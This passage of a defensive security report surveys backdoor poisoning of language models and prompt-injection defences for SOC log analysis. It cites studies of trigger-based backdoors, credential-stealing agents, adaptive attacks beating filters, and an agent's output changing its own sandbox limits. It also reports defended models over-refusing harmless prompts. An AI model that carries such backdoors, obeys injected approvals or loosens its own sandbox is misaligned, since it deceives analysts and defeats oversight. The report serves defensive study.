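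In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a very similar dose worked. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the triggered requests. It behaved normally on all requests without the trigger and on 93% of those with a similar phrase.

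Results for classifiers are more mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that label messages "safe" or "unsafe", including versions of the two models in the Alice study. The most successful attack on Qwen3-4B made it label every harmful message safe when a trigger such as the word "pls" was present, compared with 1% without the trigger. The most successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B made it label only 15% of harmful messages safe, far below the 100% that Karlsen and Eilertsen report for Llama, although the tasks and training methods differ.

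Their broader warning about benchmarks has better support. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained agents to send a user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. The agents did so in at least 99.6% of triggered cases and at most 0.6% of other cases. The larger poisoned models had average scores on 18 benchmarks within 0.6 percentage points of the original's.

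### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly and colleagues tested whether adding correct data dilutes the effect of a fixed number of false examples. They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The poisoned documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

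The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet attacking them took no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. At the largest size, 90 examples are less than 0.1% of the data, whereas Alice's false alerts made up 9%.

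A SOC that fine-tunes a model on its own past alerts therefore cannot protect it just by collecting more of them. A hundred false labels could do as much harm among 100,000 alerts as among 1,000, and would be harder to spot. False labels can also come from the SOC's own analysts. If they habitually close alerts about a system administrator, whose legitimate tools resemble an intruder's, the model could learn to ignore that account. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that if a detector keeps old examples for later rounds of training, each round repeats the false labels.

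Backdooring a security model may take more or fewer than 250 poisoned examples, so that figure is not a safety limit. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the mix of data in 161 training runs and found that no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. Raising the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the weights, lowered the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed from 90 to 20.

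In the scenario that Karlsen and Eilertsen describe, the number of false examples is also no obstacle, because the attacker publishes the model and controls all of its training. An attack that needs only a small, constant number of examples is more useful to someone who can only slip them into another party's data.

### What provenance can and cannot show

Provenance is the record of where a model and its training data came from. A digital signature can confirm that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but it offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker. Malware scanning can also miss a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary scanners can look for, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code.

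Access to the training data helps more. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes counting words in the data to find triggers. In the Alice data, a count by username and label would show 100 alerts about one person, all labelled benign even though they name tools such as Mimikatz. A dishonest publisher could supply a cleaned copy of the data, so it is safer to fine-tune the original model on the inspected data and use that model instead of the downloaded one. This works only if the original model has no backdoor of its own.

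Raghuram and colleagues also propose further training on a small set of clean examples. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 corrective examples cut a backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a team that has never suspected Alice's account would not know which examples to write.

Tools that search a model for hidden triggers are improving but fit this case poorly. One sign Microsoft's scanner looks for is a trigger that makes the output unusually predictable, but an alert classifier with two possible answers is often predictable anyway. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original and searches for new phrases that keep recurring in its responses. It caught 45 of 53 successful attacks on text-writing tasks, but a one-word verdict contains no such phrase. The method in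 *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) needs only the weights. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but in none of the 16 made by an attacker who knew how the method worked.

### Testing by user and attack type

A SOC has an advantage over a general-purpose scanner because it knows which names appear in its alerts. It can test them directly:

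1. Collect malicious alerts of several types that the model correctly flags under an invented username.
2. Replace the invented name with each real username in turn, leaving the rest of the alert unchanged.
3. Count how often the verdict changes to "benign" for each name.

If the Alice models always answer "benign", they would fail at the first step because they would produce no correctly flagged alerts to collect. A real backdoor would show up at the third step as one name that changes nearly every verdict. With 20 alerts and 2,000 users, the test requires 40,000 short answers from the model, which a team can feasibly run on its own hardware.

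Hughes and colleagues ran a larger search of this kind, trying about 24,000 words on some 150 prompts each. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. The search was uninformative for one Qwen classifier because 97% of the random words also changed its label. A SOC that saw the same pattern should reject the model, but could not conclude that anyone had targeted a particular user.

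Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor too, so a tester may not need the exact trigger. For example, an account named "alice.admin" might expose a backdoor planted for "Alice".

Testers can substitute process names, computers and attack types in the same way, since a backdoor could instead hide one hacking tool for every user. Combinations are harder to cover because a backdoor might require both a particular user and a particular attack type, and 2,000 users and 50 attack types make 100,000 pairs. The trigger might also be outside the alert's fields. The agents in *SilentCall* seldom misbehaved when the system date was before 2026, so testers should vary the date too.

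### Comparing verdicts with a second detector

Running another detector on the same alerts can reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody thought to test. The team would compare the two sets of verdicts by user and by attack type, looking for a group in which the new model dismisses far more alerts than the other detector.

How well this works depends on the second detector. The correctly trained Llama model flagged 80% of Alice's malicious alerts, so it would disagree with a backdoored model on those. The correctly trained Qwen model would disagree on only 29%, which might look like normal variation between models. Two models tuned on the same poisoned data would agree on all of Alice's alerts, as both did here, so the second detector should come from a different supplier and be trained on different data.

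The comparison also requires attacks on which the two detectors could disagree. If nobody has yet misused Alice's account, the detectors may agree about Alice for months and first disagree during a real intrusion. The team could replay old attacks under current usernames to look for the disagreement before then.

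## System designs that limit the damage

A second detector protects a SOC even if nobody finds the backdoor in the first. Designers can treat prompt injection the same way, by assuming that some attacks will fool the model and limiting what a fooled model can do. They should do so mainly because defences that rely on the model, or a filter in front of it, to reject every attack have a poor record.

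### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

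Of the two defences that work through the prompt, one marks the trusted text and the other repeats the user's request after the outside data. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of the four injection filters failed against over 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. Two of these filters, from Protect AI and Google, had also missed nearly all the injected logs in *LogJack*.

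These figures are close to a worst case. The automated attacker had plenty of computing power and received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A SOC's filter would not normally report its scores to an intruder, but an intruder could still practise on a filter that anyone can download. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks but not sufficient on their own.

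*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The same approach may work for an agent's commands, which a program can compare with a list of permitted ones. It is less likely to work for summaries, because there is no complete list of false statements about an intrusion for a program to check them against.

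### Defences that react to surface patterns

Some defences also reject harmless text. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injection. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. One defended version of Llama 3 refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, while the undefended model refused the second only 4% of the time. The defended model had apparently learned that attacks come late in a prompt.

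Adding a single word common in attack examples raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. Accuracy fell by up to 40% on subjects missing from the defence's training data.

Security logs could set off all three reactions. They make long prompts on a specialised subject, and ordinary Linux logs often contain "sudo", a command for acting as administrator. Li and colleagues give "sudo" as an example of a trigger word. An attack worded as a polite false approval contains no such word, so this kind of defence could accept it while rejecting routine entries.

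Separate filters have a similar problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Protect AI's filter caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. Deepset's filter caught nearly every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

A filter that examines only the words can classify a text by its style rather than its intent. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by using a language model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. PIShield takes the list that one chosen layer produces for the last word or part of a word and gives it to a simple classifier, called a probe. Zou and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 texts, half of which contained injected instructions.

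PIShield uses a probe to detect injections from a model's internal representations. This relies on the idea that a model trained to follow instructions must represent somewhere that a text contains an instruction, however the attacker words it. PIShield missed 1.4% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts. It took 0.033 seconds per text, compared with about a second for a method that asks a language model whether the text contains an injection. When the attacker knew the model and the probe, PIShield still missed at most 2% of attacks.

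That adaptive test used one optimisation method for 100 rounds. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a similar method reduced a different probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%. The same attack barely affected an ordinary text filter, whose detection rate fell from 62.5% to 60%. Using both may therefore be safer than using either alone, and the paper recommends its probe only as an additional signal.

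Probes can learn misleading shortcuts too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes in the usual way on six open models, then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation that had no injection. The probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding examples of both kinds to the training data cut the rates to 17% and 11%, but the improved probes still flagged a third of harmless instructions meant for human readers, which are very common in incident tickets.

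PIShield may also miss some attacks in a SOC because it looks for instructions, and a false claim that the security team approved a scan need not contain one. Such claims were among the most effective attacks on log assistants. The SOC may also need to retest a probe whenever it rewrites its prompt, since *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) found that the performance of these detectors can depend strongly on the prompt template.

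### Parsing logs into typed fields

A parser, a program that splits a log entry into fields, can keep many injected sentences out of the prompt by checking that each field has the right type. For example, a time must be valid, and a port must be a whole number from 0 to 65,535. An attacker may still be able to put a false value in such a field, but not an instruction.

Web addresses and browser names are harder to handle because they can contain almost any text. The parser could replace a browser name with a category, such as "known" or "unrecognised", and a web address with the results of fixed tests, such as whether it contains a database command. The SIEM would keep the original text for a person to inspect. The model would lose some evidence, since the details of an attack are often in those fields.

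Parsers also take a lot of work to maintain. According to *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, Google's security operations product has about 1,000 active parsers, and its engineers spend more than 4,000 hours a year updating them. One Linux audit log in the study had 496 message formats. If a parser cannot parse an unfamiliar format, the safe choice is to withhold the text from the model, but then the model cannot help with that log until someone updates the parser.

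Sieve needs no parser. Its model writes a new search program for each question, and the program runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the network or files. On complex searches, Sieve had an average error rate of 0.10, compared with 0.34 for scripts of the kind an analyst might write in ten minutes. Showing the model only message formats, with the senders' text blanked out, would make it harder for an attacker to influence the program through a sample line.

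### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to some degree. The SOC examples in the table are illustrations.

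| Design | How it works | Possible use in a SOC | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Turning a question into one of 20 prepared searches | Nothing through the logs, because the model does not read them |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Fetching blocked requests and emailing a report to the shift leader | Falsify the report |
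| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each item and gives a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Labelling log entries and counting the labels | Change the label of its own entry |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and a model with tools handles the results without reading them | Finding a computer's name in an alert and looking up its owner | Supply the wrong name |
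| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that processes the data | Counting failed logins per address | Distort the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text that later steps do not need | Deleting a pasted request once the model has turned it into a search | Influence the search itself |

Each design makes the system less capable in some way. With map-reduce, an attacker could not split one instruction across several log entries, because no model call would read more than one entry. But a model that reads entries separately also cannot notice that a failed login, a successful one and a large download belong to the same intrusion. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that, in their example of an agent that queries databases, keeping the query results away from the model stops it from judging whether they answer the question.

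None of the designs guarantees a truthful summary. A fixed plan can ensure that the report goes to the shift leader, but a model still has to read the logs to write it.

### How CaMeL tracks where text came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines several of these designs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works and extend it to SOC tasks:

1. Plan. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
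2. Read. When the program needs information from outside text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value such as a computer's name.
3. Label. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Check. Before each tool call, rules written in ordinary code inspect the values and their labels and either allow or refuse the call.

The labels stay with the data. CaMeLoT ranks sources from most to least trusted, and a value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. For example, a sentence that combines the analyst's words with a visitor's browser name is labeled as outside text. This would help with the Sentry attack, in which one agent rewrote a false error report and passed it to another as its own finding. The rewritten report would still be labeled as outside text.

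Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a simulated SOC agent. One requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer, blocks an address or disables an account. Another forbids blocking an address that came from a model's output. That rule would prevent an agent from blocking an innocent machine whose address an attacker planted in a log, as in the false payroll workstation demonstration.

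However, the address a SOC wants to block also comes from the logs. The rule is practical only if the software can distinguish the sender's address, which the server recorded itself, from an address in the sender's text. Typed fields allow the software to make this distinction.

CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any of it runs, while CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this result because they chose mostly rules that CaMeL cannot enforce. One rule requires the agent to isolate the computer eventually, so an attacker could not succeed by persuading it to do nothing. In a real SOC, the same rule would make the agent isolate computers over false alarms.

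### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with no attacks. CaMeL completed 49. In 22 others, the plan did not do what the user had asked. CaMeL's security rules account for most or all of the remaining 26 failures.

The same model was not tested without CaMeL, so it is unclear how many tasks it would have completed unprotected. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more favourably that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on the same benchmark with comparable task performance. The choice of model and the strictness of the rules could both affect the result. Still, a SOC should expect to spend time adjusting rules that block legitimate work.

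CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or add a filter.

### Read-only tools and checks on commands

Removing an agent's ability to make changes is much simpler than tracking every value, and it would have kept the Ghostjacking agent from altering any DNS records. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends that a model reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person, a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out. Under this rule, an agent that reads requests from strangers would have almost no privileges.

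A read-only agent can still leak data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by security researcher Ariel Fogel, who cited Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A SOC agent needs the first two to do its job, so external communication is the one to remove. But Fogel warned that some attacks work with only two of the three. An attack that makes the agent write a false summary, for example, needs no outside connection.

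If the agent must make changes, a program can check each proposed command before it runs. For DNS records, the program could accept a new website address only if the company already owns it. That check would have stopped the main change in the Ghostjacking demonstration, however convincing the false fault report was.

A list of permitted commands is not enough on its own. Fogel described attacks in which such lists helped the attacker because the commands the agent needed were already approved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of commands for finding and moving files, which look harmless but together can copy sensitive files to a public drive. The program therefore has to check what each command acts on, and the agent must not be able to edit the program's rules. Fogel also reported cases in which an agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox.

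Tenet goes further and recommends never letting a tool's output drive a command, according to SC Media. Taken literally, this advice would stop an agent from fixing any problem it learned about from a log.

### Human approval of changes

Requiring a person to approve each change adds a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can make a harmful command look safe. An analyst who has approved 50 routine searches in a morning is unlikely to examine the next request closely. Asking for approval only for changes, not for searches, reduces the number of requests.

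If the agent describes its own proposal on the approval screen, an attacker may have influenced the description. Ordinary software can instead display the exact change, such as the old and new addresses in a DNS record, and mark any value that came from outside text. In the Ghostjacking case, a request to "fix the DNS fault" would have sounded helpful, but an analyst who saw an unfamiliar address replace the company's own would have had a reason to stop.

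### Signed sources, review and rollback for stored data

Limits on tools do little to protect a detector such as RAG-IDS, where a false record does damage by changing a label. Controls on stored data have to either act when a record is added or make it possible to undo the harm afterwards.

With signed sources, publishers attach a digital signature to each record, and the store rejects any record whose signature does not match. Like the fingerprints suggested earlier for the IoT assistant's descriptions, the signature exposes any later change to the record, unless the attacker has the publisher's signing key. But it does not show that the record is true. If an intruder feeds false reports to a threat-intelligence service, the service will sign them too.

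Reviewing records before ingestion deals with some of those cases. New records wait in a queue while software checks them and a person examines any that look unusual. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest an injection detector for internal knowledge bases that are too large to check by hand, and note that a company can often trace a bad document to the employee who added it. An injection detector would not flag a false label, though, and the label-consistency check in RAG-IDS made results slightly worse at high poisoning rates.

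A more direct test is to replay a set of known attacks with the new records in place and hold back any batch that changes a correct verdict to "benign". This test would miss a record aimed at an attack outside the set. Any review also delays the newest threat reports.

Rollback means returning the store to an earlier state. The software has to record where each entry came from and when, so that a team can remove everything from a compromised source at once. The team also needs to find the verdicts that relied on the bad entries. RAG-IDS retrieves five records per connection, so saving their identifiers with each verdict would be enough to find the connections to recheck. If the training data was poisoned, the team would have to restore an earlier model or train a new one.

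### A verdict the language model cannot overrule

False text does not affect a conventional classifier that reads only numbers, which is why poisoning the IoT assistant left its alarms intact. A SOC could protect triage in a similar way by letting the language model explain an alert, add evidence to it or raise its priority, but not close it.

This restriction would be sensible even without prompt injection. In Canale's test, one model closed more than half of the alerts that showed an attack, even though they contained no injected text. The classifier needs its own protection because intruders can still disguise their traffic or poison its training data.

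The drawback is that people still have to deal with every false alarm. In the earlier example of a network with a million daily connections, they would have to handle 10,099 alerts a day, of which only 100 are real.

A compromise is to let the model sort the alerts and have people check a random sample of those at the bottom. Suppose analysts review the top 1,000 and 5% of the remaining 9,099, or about 455. An intruder who pushes one alert to the bottom has a 95% chance of escaping review. An intruder whose activity raises ten alerts, all pushed to the bottom, is less safe:

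chance that analysts review at least one = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

### The hostile request in a protected pipeline

Consider again the intruder who sends an online shop a web address containing part of a database command, with a false claim in the browser name that the security team approved the activity. A pipeline with these controls could handle the request as follows:

1. Parse. The parser puts the time and the sender's network address into typed fields, and marks the web address and browser name as outside text.
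2. Detect. A signature rule recognises the database command and opens an alert that the language model cannot close.
3. Read. A model without tools reads the outside text and chooses an attack type from a fixed list. "Approved test" is not on the list. Separate software searches the SOC's own calendar for an approval and finds none.
4. Plan. A second model receives the attack type, the typed fields and the calendar result, and proposes blocking the sender for a day.
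5. Check. A program confirms that the address came from the server's own record and does not belong to the company or a partner.
6. Approve. An analyst reads a summary of the incident and decides whether to apply the block.

The intruder's sentence can no longer close the alert, choose the action or change the address, but it can still mislead the analyst who decides whether to approve the block. If the model that read the browser name also writes the summary, it may describe the request as part of a test that the security team arranged. An analyst who believes this will reject the block and close the alert, even though every control worked as designed.

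If the system displayed the calendar result and the original log entry beside the summary, the analyst might notice the contradiction. Software could also write the summary from typed fields alone, which would keep the excuse out but give the analyst less detail about what the intruder wanted. Neither measure helps if the analyst is too busy to read beyond the first line.

The intruder could also exploit the block. Many customers of a mobile network can share one public address, so if the intruder attacks from that address, the SOC might lock out real shoppers. The program in step 5 would also need to check for shared addresses.

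### Cost, delay and small models on IoT networks

Running a language model on every connection is impractical for most networks. RAG-IDS takes 1.9 seconds per connection, so a million connections would take about 22 days on the same hardware. If a conventional classifier passed on only its 10,099 alerts, the language model would take a little over five hours to process them.

Detectors add their own delay. At PIShield's speed, scanning a million log entries one after another would take about nine hours, and its false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce roughly 5,000 false alarms. Scanning only the entries that reach a prompt would take far less time. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much extra checking a probe creates if each text it flags goes to a slower check that takes one second. Per million texts, the standard probe created 88 hours of checking, and their improved probe created 21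 hours.

An IoT network seldom has the hardware for large models, but a gateway or local server may be able to run a small one. Probes suit local models because they need access to a model's internal activity, which cloud providers do not usually offer. PIShield worked on a model with 4 billion parameters. CaMeL does not require separate models for planning and reading, since *ToolFence* used the same one for both.

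Planning is the weak point. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote many plans that did not do what the user had asked, and a smaller local model would probably write even more of them. One option is to have a cloud model write the plan and a local model read the logs. CaMeL's planner needs the analyst's question but not the log text, so the logs could stay on site. For a small network with a few predictable tasks, an action selector with prepared searches may be enough, and it would need the least computing power.

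### Guidance from the NCSC and NIST

The NCSC advises organisations to plan for attacks that succeed. In the December 2025 post, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection, and therefore recommends building safeguards in ordinary code and being suspicious of any product that promises to "stop" it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

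The post also recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls could be an early warning.

The NCSC added interim guidance on agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls among the recommendations. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the guidance begins with choosing how much independence an agent needs: only making suggestions, acting with a person approving each step, or acting alone. More independence requires stronger controls. The NCSC also recommends a separate identity for each agent and a way to shut it down, and warns against relying on the model's built-in safety features.

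NIST has so far offered less guidance on language models specifically. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published on November 9, classifies attacks and defenses. In the bulletin announcing the draft, NIST (2026) describes a focus on agents and invites comments until December 18.

A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI. Its name follows a September 2026 executive order that requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans separate guidance for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. As of the project's October update, NIST had released an outline only for predictive AI, the category that includes conventional traffic classifiers.
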